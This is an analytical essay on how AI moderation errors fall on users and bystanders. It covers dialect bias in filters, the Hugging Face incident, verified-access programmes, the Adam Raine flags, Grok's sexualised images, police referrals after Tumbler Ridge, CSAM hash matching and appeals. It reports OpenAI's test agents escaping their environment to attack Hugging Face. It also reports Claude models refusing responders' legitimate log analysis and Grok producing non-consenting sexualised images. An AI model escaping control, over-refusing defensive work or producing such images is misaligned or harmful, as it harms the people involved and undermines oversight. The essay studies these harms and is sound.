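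Similar gaps appear in filters for AI image generators. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), a filter called PromptGuard stopped about 44% of harmless prompts in African American English and about 20% of those in standard American English. Another safeguard, SLD, stopped under 1% of both. The gap therefore depends on the tool, and a company can avoid it by testing for it before choosing one.

Some apparent bias comes from the test itself. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was the same for every group, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points and could plausibly have been close to zero. The original test included reclaimed slurs, which some groups use among themselves, and these caused 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black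 people. People who use those words in ordinary conversation can still be wrongly flagged.

Rates of wrongful blocks and missed harms can both differ between languages. A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR found that during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, Meta removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. This evidence also comes from social media. A chatbot's refusal rate in English is a weak guide to how often it will refuse users who write in Arabic.

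### The responders Claude wouldn't help

In August 2026 the Russian trade press reported that Claude had refused to help investigate a real attack (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*). The article summarised an essay by David Bianco of Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. The attack had happened a month earlier, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with the usual safety classifiers switched off. OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

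Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, gives the responders' own account. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which meant sending a model many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, whose guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own computers.

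The disclosure didn't name the models that refused, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that a longer account of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Fable had returned from its suspension on 1 July with a broader cybersecurity classifier, and the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. Sending Fable's flagged requests to Opus would probably not have solved the problem, since Opus was refusing too.

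Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* states that switching to GLM-5.2 after the refusals delayed the response. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, which mentions no delay, the team used AI to do in hours what would usually take days. The switch must have taken some time, but the disclosure doesn't give a figure or suggest that the attacker did more damage as a result. The case shows that a filter can obstruct a defender during an emergency, but not that the obstruction made this emergency worse.

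It might have done so at a company with fewer resources. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it could set one up quickly. Bianco argues that most security teams can't, and suggests that they arrange a fallback model beforehand and measure how often their main one refuses. Finding an alternative may be easier than this implies, because some cloud companies rent access to open models. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude blocked them while they were fixing a security flaw in their own product, and how they finished the job with a rented copy of GLM 5.3.

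In both cases, the user ended up on a model that the original provider can't monitor. If that model is good enough for the defender, it may also be good enough for an attacker, in which case the block protected nobody. A block, like fallback, helps only if the stronger model adds danger. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap with hosted ones. Hugging Face was milder, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That seems right for tasks where hosted models are still clearly better, such as finding new ways into a well-defended network, but it's harder to defend for reading a log of an attack that has already happened.

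### Checking the user instead of each request

A company can also run a *verified-access programme*, in which a user proves their identity and line of work once and the company then relaxes some filters for that account.

An identity check works where a typed claim doesn't because it is harder for an attacker to fake. Suppose a flagged request from an unknown user has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the user types "I'm authorised", the chance barely changes, since attackers can type it too. But suppose 90% of honest applicants and only 5% of malicious ones pass an identity check. The odds of harm then fall by a factor of 18 for a verified user, so the same request has about a 0.03% chance of being harmful. That is below the 0.05% threshold for blocking in the earlier example, so the service should answer. These pass rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because a malicious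 applicant who passes looks like everyone else.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels for security work:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Authorised attacks to test a system | Authorised attacks on power grids or similar systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
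| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The delay matters most to someone who is already under attack. If a company discovered a break-in on the first day of an attack like the one on Hugging Face and applied for verified access that morning, it would get its answer about halfway through the attack. In an October version of the same page, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days, by which time the attack would have been over. Verified access therefore helps people who know in advance that they will need it, but does little for an engineer who deals with a security problem twice a year.

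An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check usually takes under five minutes, and an outside company, Persona, holds the images. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also uses Persona for its programme, Daybreak, and checks signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona is therefore collecting security researchers' identity documents for two of the largest AI companies, which must make it an attractive target.

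Individuals who want Daybreak also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. The account has to be hard to steal because, if the company checks the person only once, anyone who steals it will be trusted as that person.

Data retention may be the biggest drawback for some organisations. Anthropic requires it of everyone in its programme, so that it can look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. OpenAI's programme doesn't include zero data retention by default either. The logs from a break-in can contain passwords and customers' records. Hugging Face saw keeping such data on its own systems as a benefit of GLM-5.2, and it would have lost that benefit under either programme's default terms. Anthropic's October page adds that its programme requires human review of automatic safety flags by default, so a person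 may read more of what users write once they pass the check, even though those users face fewer blocks.

Approval also doesn't end the refusals. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page for Daybreak, the lower level, Blue, leaves GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards in place, and users need the higher level, Red, to get fewer refusals from that model. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked from doing permitted work.

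These programmes make fewer decisions than a filter, but a mistake in one of them affects everything the user does. OpenAI removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success. Its support staff can't override a failed verification. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants wrongly refused by Anthropic's programme can try again after seven days, and meanwhile they keep the ordinary model with the ordinary filters. The mistake therefore does much less harm than a ban, though more than one blocked reply.

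### Hundreds of flags

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that the systems never responded to a flag by ending a conversation or bringing in a person.

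If the parents' account is accurate, the detector worked reasonably well, and the main problem was that its scores led to almost no action, rather than where the threshold was set. Even a system that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to intervene. The rise over several months was also strong evidence, so no single message had to be decisive. The parents also allege one serious detection failure, in which a photograph from his last day that showed his preparations got a self-harm score of 0%.

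OpenAI answered in November 2025 and denied that it had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that he had violated terms that prohibit bypassing them and bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. No court had ruled on either account at that point.

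The reply about the 100 messages deserves some weight because the service did respond. But it responded in the mildest way available, with a suggestion in the conversation that only he saw. Repeating a warning that has failed dozens of times is unlikely to help, and a system that counts violations before banning an account could also count these warnings.

OpenAI conceded in a post on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. It also wrote that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and it was adjusting their thresholds. In September it introduced parental controls, with a small trained team reviewing signs of self-harm before sending parents the alerts mentioned earlier. It also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

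Another change was to estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to those who seem to be under 18. This produces false positives of its own, because the system mistakes some adults for teenagers. These adults can correct the error by verifying their age through Persona, so preventing missed harms this way means more adults have to show their face or a document.

The scale explains why OpenAI doesn't ask a person to review every flag. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this, but strangers would be reading the most private conversations of over a million people, most of whom would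 come to no harm. Some might stop confiding in the chatbot or in anyone. Reviewers would have far fewer cases if the system sent them only the accounts with repeated high scores over several weeks. If his parents' description is accurate, Adam Raine's account would have been among them.

### Three million images

Harm in a private conversation usually builds up over weeks, but it can spread quickly when a chatbot's output is public. At the end of December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that they could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the result in the same thread within moments.

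Two counts of the images used large samples and reached similar conclusions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* counted 4.4 million images over nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The campaign group didn't examine users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures that nobody would object to, such as images of invented people or users' own photos. Its figure for children is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on only about 100 sampled images.

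Human review before action would have changed the product here, because Grok could no longer have answered within moments. At 30 seconds an image, checking all 4.6 million would have taken about 440 eight-hour shifts a day, which a large platform might be able to staff. Review after action came too late for the people in the pictures. The campaign group found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly visible on 15 January, a week after the period it studied.

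An automatic block would have been unusually easy to justify. Most of the earlier examples involve harms so rare that nearly every flag is false, but in this case, on the campaign group's figures, about 65% of all the images were sexualised. Even if a crude classifier had caught only 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, about 88% of its flags would have been correct. The company could also have refused the requests without an image classifier, by not letting strangers edit photos of real people.

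X restricted Grok's image generation in stages. On 9 January 2026, it let only paying subscribers generate images through replies, which reduced the number of images but left the capability available to anyone who paid. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user, and that X would block such images in countries where they are illegal. Reuters reporters then tested the new limits with photos of themselves and colleagues. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of a later 43, in many cases after the reporters had told it that the person pictured didn't consent.

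Regulators moved quickly by their own standards, but most of the images in the two counts already existed when Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, both partly over whether X had assessed the risks before releasing the feature. Opening an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

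### What happened when Meta raised its thresholds

These cases don't show how both kinds of error change when a company deliberately moves a threshold. The best evidence on that comes from social media. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had been removing too much content. It estimated that one or two out of every ten removals might be mistakes. It said it would now use automatic detection mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For milder violations it would usually wait for a user report, and it would require much higher confidence from its systems before removing anything.

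Meta's report for the first three months of 2025 stated that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half compared with the previous quarter. It also gave the *prevalence* of harmful posts on Facebook, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break a given rule:

| Share of Facebook views | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
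| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Halving mistakes for a rise of a few hundredths of a percentage point may be a worse exchange than it looks, because a system also makes fewer mistakes when it removes fewer posts. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts and 150 of the removals are wrong. If it stopped making half of those removals, chosen at random, mistakes would also fall by half, to about 75, but the system would be no more accurate and about 425 harmful posts would stay up. Meta later reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Compared with the earlier rough guess of 80–90%, these figures suggest that accuracy improved somewhat and that much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less.

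The rise in prevalence is also hard to interpret. Meta blamed the increase in bullying on a surge of such posts in March, and the increase in violent content partly on its own effort to make fewer mistakes. It had loosened its rules on hateful speech in the same announcement, so some posts that counted as violations in 2024 no longer did, and the prevalence of hate speech before and after the change isn't comparable. Even a rise of 0.02 percentage points in violent content means another 20 million views of it for every 100 billion views overall.

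For an AI service, the most useful part of the experiment is the division by severity, which the cost rule recommends. The reliance on user reports transfers badly, because private conversations with a chatbot rarely produce them. A chatbot company that raised its thresholds in the same way would make fewer wrongful blocks, but it would lack the main safeguard that Meta kept, which was user reports.

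### Who bears each mistake

| Mistake | Who bears it | Who notices | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongly blocked reply | The user | The user, at once | Usually, with a retry or another model |
| A block during an emergency | The user, and everyone who depends on them | The user, at once | Only if another tool is ready |
| A wrongly refused application for access | The applicant | The applicant | Often, after a delay |
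| Ignored signs of self-harm | The user and their family | Perhaps nobody until it's too late | Not after a death |
| A public sexualised image | The person in the picture | That person, if they find it | Deletion stops new views but not copies |

Wrongful blocks affect customers, who know they were blocked, can show other people the notice, and can take their money elsewhere. The people harmed when a system misses something are often bystanders, or are in no state to complain. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about wrongful blocks. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology rules within two months of the launch. OpenAI's changes after Adam Raine's death followed a lawsuit.

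A lawsuit or a scandal can push a company the other way, toward blocking more, because one documented death attracts far more attention than 100,000 refused homework questions. Neither kind of pressure depends much on how often each mistake happens. Missed harms are the more serious error, but the data on them is worse because most are among the unflagged items.

Both errors can fall on the same people. *Not Safe for All* found that some filters blocked more harmless prompts from dialect speakers, while others caught fewer of their toxic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. It also complied with hateful prompts about Jewish people more often than with those about Muslims, though both compliance rates were below 0.2%. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. For groups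 like these, moving the threshold only trades one harm for the other, and the remedy is a classifier that interprets their words correctly.

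## When should a flag lead to a police report, and who decides?

Most moderation mistakes affect only a company and its user. A police report involves the state, which can search a home or put someone in jail. But if the company doesn't report a real threat, people may die. Chatbot companies now decide whether to report hundreds of times a year, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

### From a flag to a referral

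In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. Automatic tools look for signs of a violation. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and *hash matching*, which compares files with known illegal ones.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a closer look.
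3. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
4. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

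Human reviewers read the conversation before anyone reports it to the police. Banning a user and referring them to the police are separate decisions that need different evidence. For a ban, reviewers only have to judge what the user has already written, but for a referral they have to predict what the user will do, often from a few pages of text.

### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI reports threats against other people to the police but not threats of self-harm, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a man arrested after such a report. For self-harm it has milder options, including the alerts to parents described earlier. These arrive by email, text message or push notification and contain only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, and parents can't read the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI also announced a *trusted contact* feature that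 lets adults choose in advance someone for the company to notify.

A mistaken notice to a parent or an adult user's chosen contact usually leads only to an awkward conversation, so a company can send one on much weaker evidence than it needs for a police report. The exception is a teenager whose distress is about the parent, because a notice could make home more dangerous. Adults can avoid this problem because they choose their own contact. Neither kind of notice protects a stranger whom the user plans to attack.

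### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the activity hadn't met the bar for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

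Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

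OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government to explain what had gone wrong and what would change. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. The company had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automatic thresholds.

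### What the reviewers had to decide

People had already reviewed the case and argued about it, so requiring human review wouldn't have changed the outcome. The dispute is about the test they applied and the evidence they could see.

The word "imminent" was a large part of the problem. The attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who found the threat credible could have concluded that it wasn't imminent. OpenAI's current test still requires a risk to be both imminent and credible. If the June 2025 account would now meet that test, OpenAI must be interpreting "imminent" more loosely than before, but it doesn't explain how loosely in its public statement.

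Hindsight also makes it easy to promise to report someone who has since killed eight people. A fairer test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violent content in June 2025, without knowing what happened afterwards, and count how many would be reported to the police. The criteria would look excellent if that number were 5, but if it were 5,000, they would have led the police to a great many people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't published such a count.

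O'Leary wrote in her letter that outside experts had started helping to refine the criteria "several months" earlier, so the revision was probably under way before the attack. A company that loosens its criteria can apply the new ones to closed cases, which would take much less work than reviewing each day's new flags. If OpenAI had done so in the autumn of 2025, it might have found the account in time.

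The reviewers also saw only part of the evidence. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI had no way to connect this to what its reviewers saw, but the police could have asked both companies for records and checked whether she had access to guns. This is a good reason to report earlier than a company's own evidence would justify. But even such a check intrudes on people who turn out to be harmless.

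When a company bans a user without reporting them, the user learns that the company is suspicious, but nobody else does. The ban may also push the user somewhere no one knows their history. Van Rootselaar first moved to another account. According to OpenAI's court filings, she later complained about ChatGPT's newer models and wrote that she would use other AI tools, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

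Some of the staff wanted to call the police, but letting any single reviewer do so could lead to many false reports. Suppose 12 reviewers discuss each case, and each independently misjudges 1% of the harmless ones. About 11% of the harmless cases would then reach the police. A better rule might let any reviewer send a disputed case to an expert outside the company's management, who would decide whether to call the police.

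### What courts and parliaments are doing

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California, where OpenAI is based. In September 2026, a law firm announced 30 more on behalf of school staff and students (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The premier of British Columbia blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, and the province then sued as well. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, partly because it considers British Columbia the right place to try them (motions quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

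OpenAI also denies that it had to warn anyone. It told the court that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). That duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the person threatened. OpenAI's position has some force, since a therapist knows each patient and is trained to judge them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and reads very few of their conversations. But its staff did read some of the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable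 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), but that is harder to argue about the Tumbler Ridge account, which a dozen employees discussed.

The company's other defence is that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports these figures from a filing that became public on 7 December, in which OpenAI also complains that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. The figures may help show that the model behaved well, but they also suggest that the service's combined records held far more evidence about this user than the few days of messages its staff debated.

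The conversations should help outsiders to decide. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, except for passages such as advice on making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). This American law restricts companies from disclosing users' messages, but lets them do so voluntarily in an emergency. If it doesn't cover chatbots, companies will be freer to report their users, and users will lose one of their legal protections.

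The Canadian government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026, lists "emergency measures in crisis situations" among the duties of chatbot services. On its own, that phrase could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, told The Canadian Press (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026) that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out.

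### How many harmless people would the police hear about?

The earlier base-rate examples showed that most flags for rare harms are false, and planned murder is very rare. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users over three months, and one in a million of them is planning an attack and discusses it with the chatbot. Each stage of the process passes some cases to the next. All the rates in this table are invented.

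| Stage | Real threats passed on | Harmless users passed on | Real threats left | Harmless users left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 90% | 0.1% | 720 | 800,000 |
| First reviewer | 80% | 1% | 576 | 8,000 |
| Deeper investigation | 80% | 2% | 461 | 160 |

If the system reported every flag automatically, the police would hear about more than 1,000 harmless people for each real threat. If it reported only the cases the first reviewer escalated, there would be 14 harmless people for each real threat. Even after the deeper investigation, about a quarter of the reports would be wrong, and the process would have missed 339 of the 800 real threats. Real stages would probably do worse, because they make some of the same mistakes. For example, the classifier and both sets of reviewers could mistake a novelist's draft of a murderer's diary for a real threat.

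The cost rule needs a change before it can set a threshold for reports. It assumes that acting on a harmful case prevents the harm, but the police may not be able to prevent an attack. If *e* is the chance that a report prevents it, reporting is cheaper than silence when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *eM*).

Suppose a wrongful report costs $50,000, a murder costs $10 million, and a report prevents one planned murder in ten. Reporting someone is then worthwhile if the probability that they are planning a murder is above about 4.8%. The average probability among cases that remain after the first review is 6.7%, so if the company could only report the whole group or nobody, it should report the whole group without investigating further. It would then report 8,000 harmless people every three months.

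Most people would find that unacceptable, partly for a reason the formula leaves out. The police would have to look into more than 8,500 reports instead of about 600, so each report, including the good ones, would get less attention. If the chance of preventing a murder fell from 10% to 5%, the threshold would rise to about 9.1%, and reporting the whole group would no longer be worthwhile.

We don't yet have real data to replace these invented rates. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but it didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. Even full figures wouldn't show whether someone the police stopped would otherwise have gone through with it.

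A Florida case shows that police can use evidence an AI company can't see. A 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her in the car park of her gym. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff. Detectives compared them with the messages he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, APPSO reports. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI's report may have saved her life, or he may never have meant to act. The messages he sent her, which OpenAI couldn't see, were good evidence that he was at least a danger to her peace.

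### Objections to reporting

In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the complaint is reasonable, because a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just proposed writing a thriller. Companies could address this by sending both sides of the relevant conversation.

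A wider objection, raised by APPSO and familiar to therapists, is that people who fear being reported will hide their thoughts. Someone with violent fantasies who might have accepted help may decide to tell nobody. OpenAI can reply that it reports only threats to others, and that 200 referrals in three months is very few for hundreds of millions of users. But a frightened user doesn't know which thoughts count as a threat, and the small number of reports will reassure only people who know about it. I know of no measurement of how many people have kept quiet because of the policy.

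Clear public criteria would help. In Brinsa (2026), *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant points out that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so. One had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, and a company is badly placed to judge such a threat calmly, though it could hardly ignore one. Publishing a threshold might help some dangerous users stay below it, but OpenAI has published its general test, and an attacker learns very little from a phrase such as "imminent and credible".

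The law could also push companies to report too much. An Epoch Times article on the Canadian bill warns that chatbot companies could become intermediaries between users and the police, and argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give them every incentive to err on the side of caution. The worry is plausible because a company could lose a fortune by missing a killer but almost nothing by filing an unnecessary report. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's own review of the bill, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

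OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful addition would be the number of cases at each stage and what the police found.

### Known images and new ones

Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than threats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026. That is about 300 for every violence referral, using the later quarterly rate for referrals. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews them and sends them to the police. OpenAI explains in an earlier release that one user or file can produce several reports, so the figure isn't a count of suspects.

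These reports require no prediction, because possessing the material is already a crime. Identification is also far more certain for known images, because the service checks each upload against a list of images that people have already judged illegal. It does this by comparing *hashes*, which are short strings of numbers that software computes from files. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match resized or slightly edited copies, with a somewhat higher risk of error.

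A classifier has to judge images that people may never have seen before. Suppose users upload 100 million harmless images and 1,000 new illegal ones. If hash matching wrongly matches one harmless image in a billion, it will probably flag none of the harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 will flag 10,000 harmless images, so even if it catches every illegal one, only about 9% of its flags will be right. These rates are again invented, but the methods do differ in kind, because hash matching applies a person's earlier decision to every copy of an image, whereas no person has judged what a classifier flags until someone looks at it.

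Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) separates the two methods for January to June 2026:

| Source of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| Sum of these categories | 14,825 |
| Total that Anthropic states | 15,079 |

The page doesn't explain the missing 254 reports. Hash matching accounts for about 84% of the stated total, so most of the reports came from the more reliable method. Review before action matters most for the 2,018 reports from the classifier, for which Anthropic gives no error rate.

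### A father's photographs

A human reviewer can still misjudge a new image. In August 2022, *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father's phone automatically copied them to his Google account. Google's classifier flagged the photographs, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police obtained warrants for his data and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account. The investigator had struggled to reach him because he had lost his email address and phone number along with it.

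Google told the newspaper that its moderators review flagged images before a report, so a person probably reviewed these too. The reviewer could see the photographs but not the nurse's request that made them innocent, so a longer look wouldn't have helped. Google could have avoided much of the harm by asking the father for an explanation before permanently closing his account, although a warning might also give a guilty user time to destroy evidence.

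### When nobody looked

*United States v. Wilson* (2021) concerned whether the police needed a warrant to open files that nobody at Google had viewed. Google's software had matched four images attached to Wilson's emails to ones that its employees had earlier judged to be child sexual abuse material. Google reported the images automatically, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children passed them to the police without opening them. An officer viewed them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

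The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police can generally repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the government's argument that the officer had stayed within that limit. Google's staff had looked at other copies but never at Wilson's files, and the officer learned more by viewing those files than he had from the match. The court held that the officer had needed a warrant and overturned the conviction.

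Other courts have been more willing to rely on a hash match. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed a detective to open matched files because the match made their contents virtually certain. That is persuasive about accuracy, but the Ninth Circuit was deciding how far the police could search without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a classifier's flag on a new image, since nobody has viewed any copy. A threat that OpenAI's reviewers have read before referring it is probably different, because the police would be reading what the company had already read.

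In the states where *Wilson* applies, a company can have a moderator open each matched file before reporting it, which means someone has to look at thousands of images of abuse. Or the company can report the match without opening the file, and the police can use the match to apply for a warrant. A reliable match should be enough to get one. Applying for a warrant takes the police longer, but it spares the moderator and lets a judge decide whether anyone should open the file.

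## Can an appeal afterwards replace a review beforehand?

An appeal system lets software act at once and has a person check only the cases that users contest. This saves a lot of work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals. At five minutes per case, reviewing every ban beforehand would have taken about 900 people working full-time, while reviewing the appeals would have taken about 32. But wrongly banned users stay banned until someone corrects the mistake, and they have to ask for the correction themselves.

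### What an appeal needs

Users can't appeal an action they don't know about. A ban is obvious, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to throttle the access of people it suspects, which a user could mistake for a slow connection. Users also could not have contested Fable 5's secretly weakened answers.

Users also need to know why they were banned. A student banned for asking about toxins could send a letter from their lab, but may not know to do so if told only that the account broke the rules. Detailed reasons also help attackers, so a company might name the rule without identifying the messages that led to the ban.

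An appeal route has to work for someone who has just lost an account. Anthropic's appeal form is open only to people who log in with the banned account, which works as long as they can still log in. They can also export their data from the same screen, with limits for some violations. Someone whose organisation is on hold for unusual activity can click a button to request a review, while someone who disputes a warning has to send an email.

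The second reviewer needs the original conversation and anything the user adds, and has to be free to disagree with the first decision. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's score will probably confirm it. (EU law doesn't let online platforms leave complaints to software alone.)

Finally, an appeal needs a quick answer. According to Anthropic's help page, replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. New models often come with new classifiers, so appeals may be slowest when mistakes are most common.

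### What an appeal can't undo

An appeal doesn't help when a reply is blocked, because the user will have retried or given up long before a person reads the appeal. It also can't undo a report to the police or restore the hours an incident responder lost during an attack. A business that loses access may lose customers before it gets it back.

Appeals also correct only wrongful actions, because hardly anyone contests a missed harm.

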